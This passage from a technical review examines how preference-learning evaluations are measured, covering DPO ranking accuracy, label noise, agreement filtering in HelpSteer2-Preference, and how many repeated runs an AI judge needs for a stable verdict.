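The ideal figures in the table are medians over five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, and the gaps between the ideal and measured figures range from 19 to 59 points. DPO changed the measured rankings very little. By whole-response probability, Zephyr ranked 41.5% of the pairs correctly before DPO and 42.1% after.

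The ideals are probably too high, though. Since a larger $\beta$ can only lower the ideal, the median is the value at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 1$, a 3–1 vote shifts the log-ratio by 1.1 nats and a unanimous vote by 6.9. Shifts that small could raise whole-response accuracy from about 42% to 99% only if the reference policy was nearly undecided on almost every pair it ranked wrongly. But on UltraFeedback prompts, Yang and colleagues found that the reference policy's log-probability gaps had a standard deviation of 47 nats. The per-token ideals also seem to exaggerate the correction, by applying the amount meant for a whole response to the average of its tokens.

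Four votes also overstate certainty. A pair with a preference probability of 0.8 gets four identical votes 41% of the time, and the formula then gives a shift of 69 nats at $\beta = 0.1$, when the correct shift is 13.9. A rough estimate of the true ideal assumes that the reference gaps are normally distributed with the spread that Yang and colleagues found, and that 42% of pairs start out correctly ranked. Under these assumptions, if every pair had a preference probability of 0.8, a perfectly fitted policy would rank only about 53% of them correctly.

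A low ranking accuracy doesn't by itself mean that training failed. Chen and colleagues prove that a pair is ranked correctly only if its DPO loss is at or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, where $c$ is the reference policy's log-probability gap in favor of the rejected response. For a gap of 20 nats at $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has to fall to 0.13. A policy that correctly learns a preference probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, so it still ranks the rejected response higher. To reverse the ranking, its preference probability would have to be at least 0.88.

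In practice, training stops well before most rankings change. When Chen and colleagues trained a Pythia model on HH, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference policy's wrong rankings by the time validation loss was lowest. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Held-out accuracy and win rate diverged similarly in the *Ultra-DPO* experiments. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

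Later work still uses ranking accuracy because tracking win rates during training takes a lot of resources. *AMaPO* (2025) uses it as the main measure but notes that it predicts performance only within a certain range of KL divergence. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) trains on ranked lists of responses and measures how well the policy's probabilities reproduce the target order. Every ranked training method it tested improved the rank correlation over the untrained model. But a better order doesn't guarantee better text, since one of these methods, PL-DPO, won only 48.57% of comparisons against one of the four base models.

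### Testing where people agree

AI judges look much better on items that people agree about. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) collected dialogues by professional script writers and had language models write alternative turns. Five people rated each new turn on whether its content and style matched the original and whether it was a reasonable reply. The researchers then compared the AI judges' ratings with the most common human rating.

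| Agreement among the five raters | Yes/no judge | Judge using a scale from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two agree | 0.755 | 0.34 |
| Three or four agree | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| All five agree | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five raters agreed on about a quarter of the items. These are ratings of single turns, so the numbers don't apply directly to preference pairs. The yes/no column is a little puzzling, because at least three of five raters always agree when there are only two options. The raters probably used a longer scale that the researchers collapsed into two categories for this judge.

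Some of the improvement would appear even with a perfect judge. If 60% of the population prefers response A, the majority of five raters prefers A only 68% of the time, so a judge that always picks the population's favorite would be marked wrong on nearly a third of such pairs. If 80% prefer A, the same judge would match the majority of five 94% of the time. The drop in the judges' scores on divided items therefore reflects both the judges' mistakes and noise in the majority labels.

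Label noise is a good reason to test on clear pairs. Suppose one model identifies the response most annotators prefer on 90% of pairs, and another does so on 80%. If annotators are unanimous on every pair, the measured accuracies differ by ten points. If each label matches the majority preference with probability 0.6, the measured accuracies are 58% and 56%, and detecting the difference takes about 25 times as many pairs.

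*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model only on the 291 pairs labeled "much better", about 35% of the 821 judgments that passed its quality checks, because people had repeated their "slightly better" choices less consistently. The model reached 72.8% accuracy, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their strong preferences.

But the model may still have a good deal to learn, because the ceiling may be higher than the 73.9% repeat rate. The earlier limits also apply to repeat labels, and they put the ceiling for this rate between 73.9% and 84.6%. It could be even higher, since the study counted a change from "much better" to "about the same" as a failure to repeat. The repeat rate also comes from only 46 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 13 points.

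The study also reports accuracy by the model's confidence, which requires no extra labels. Accuracy was 83.7% on the more confident half of the pairs, which implies about 62% on the other half, so the model's confidence partly indicates which choices it can predict. These figures don't show whether people would choose differently if asked again about the less confident half, or whether their choices are stable and the model fails to predict them.

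Filtering can make raters look more consistent than they are. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five people to compare each pair of responses on a six-point scale from −3 to 3, with no zero. They kept the three most similar answers for each pair and averaged them. They then dropped the 10% of pairs where those answers were more than two points apart, and the 22% where the average rounded to zero. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878.

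Together, these rules remove every pair whose three retained answers disagree about the winner, so the final labels are unanimous by construction. Answers on both sides of zero can be within two points of each other only if they are all −1 or 1, and then their average rounds to zero. If five people answered −3, −3, 1, 1 and 1, the rules would keep the three 1s and record a consistent slight preference, although two people strongly preferred the other response. The same kind of selection would produce perfect agreement from raters who flipped coins, so the higher kappa doesn't mean that new raters would agree more often.

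Wang and colleagues applied the filter to the validation pairs as well as the training pairs. A test set filtered this way can measure whether a model gets clear cases right, but it can't detect a model that is just as confident on pairs that divide raters. It even favors that confidence, because the best prediction for a unanimous label is a probability of 1. Removing inconsistent raters instead of contested pairs can change which answer counts as correct, as Ghafouri and colleagues found with harm ratings. Reporting results separately for each level of agreement, as in the table above, keeps the clear cases and also shows results for the contested ones.

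### How many runs an AI judge needs

Win rates are computed without fixed test labels, because an AI judge gives a new verdict for each comparison, but each verdict is also usually a single sample. To find out how many runs a stable verdict takes, Yagubyan used each judge's 50 verdicts on each of 29 close pairs. Yagubyan repeatedly sampled smaller sets from each group of 50 and measured how often the majority of a smaller set matched the majority of all 50.

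| Pairs | Runs for a 90% match | Runs for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 11 |
| Flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| Flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | more than 50 |

A single run matched 86.6% of the time. A 95% match took 11 runs on average, but few individual pairs need close to 11, because the number rises steeply as a judge approaches indifference. If a judge picks its favorite of two responses 80% of the time, seven runs are enough. At 60% it takes about 65 runs, and at 55% about 270. If the judge picks each response equally often, no number of runs will produce a stable winner, and "tie" is the accurate verdict.

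Yagubyan converts the flip rate into a "noise budget" for leaderboards. With a mean flip rate of 13.6%, about 14 verdicts in a 100-question benchmark would differ from the judge's usual answer, which Yagubyan says could reverse the order of models within ten points of each other. That estimate overstates the danger, because some flips help a model and others hurt it. Based on the average flip rates for stable and unstable pairs, the win rate from one rerun of the judge on the same 100 questions would have a standard deviation of at most about 3.3 points, which is still enough to reorder models a few points apart.

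The choice of questions affects a measured win rate more than the judge's variation between runs does. With 100 questions, one run each and a win rate near 50%, the total standard error is 5 percentage points. Running the judge 11 times per question would reduce it only to about 3.9 points, while using the same 1,100 runs on 1,100 different questions would reduce it to 1.5. Neither approach corrects a consistent bias, such as a judge's preference for its own writing. Repeated runs are more useful when no questions can be added to the benchmark, or when a developer needs a reliable verdict on each pair, such as for a training label.
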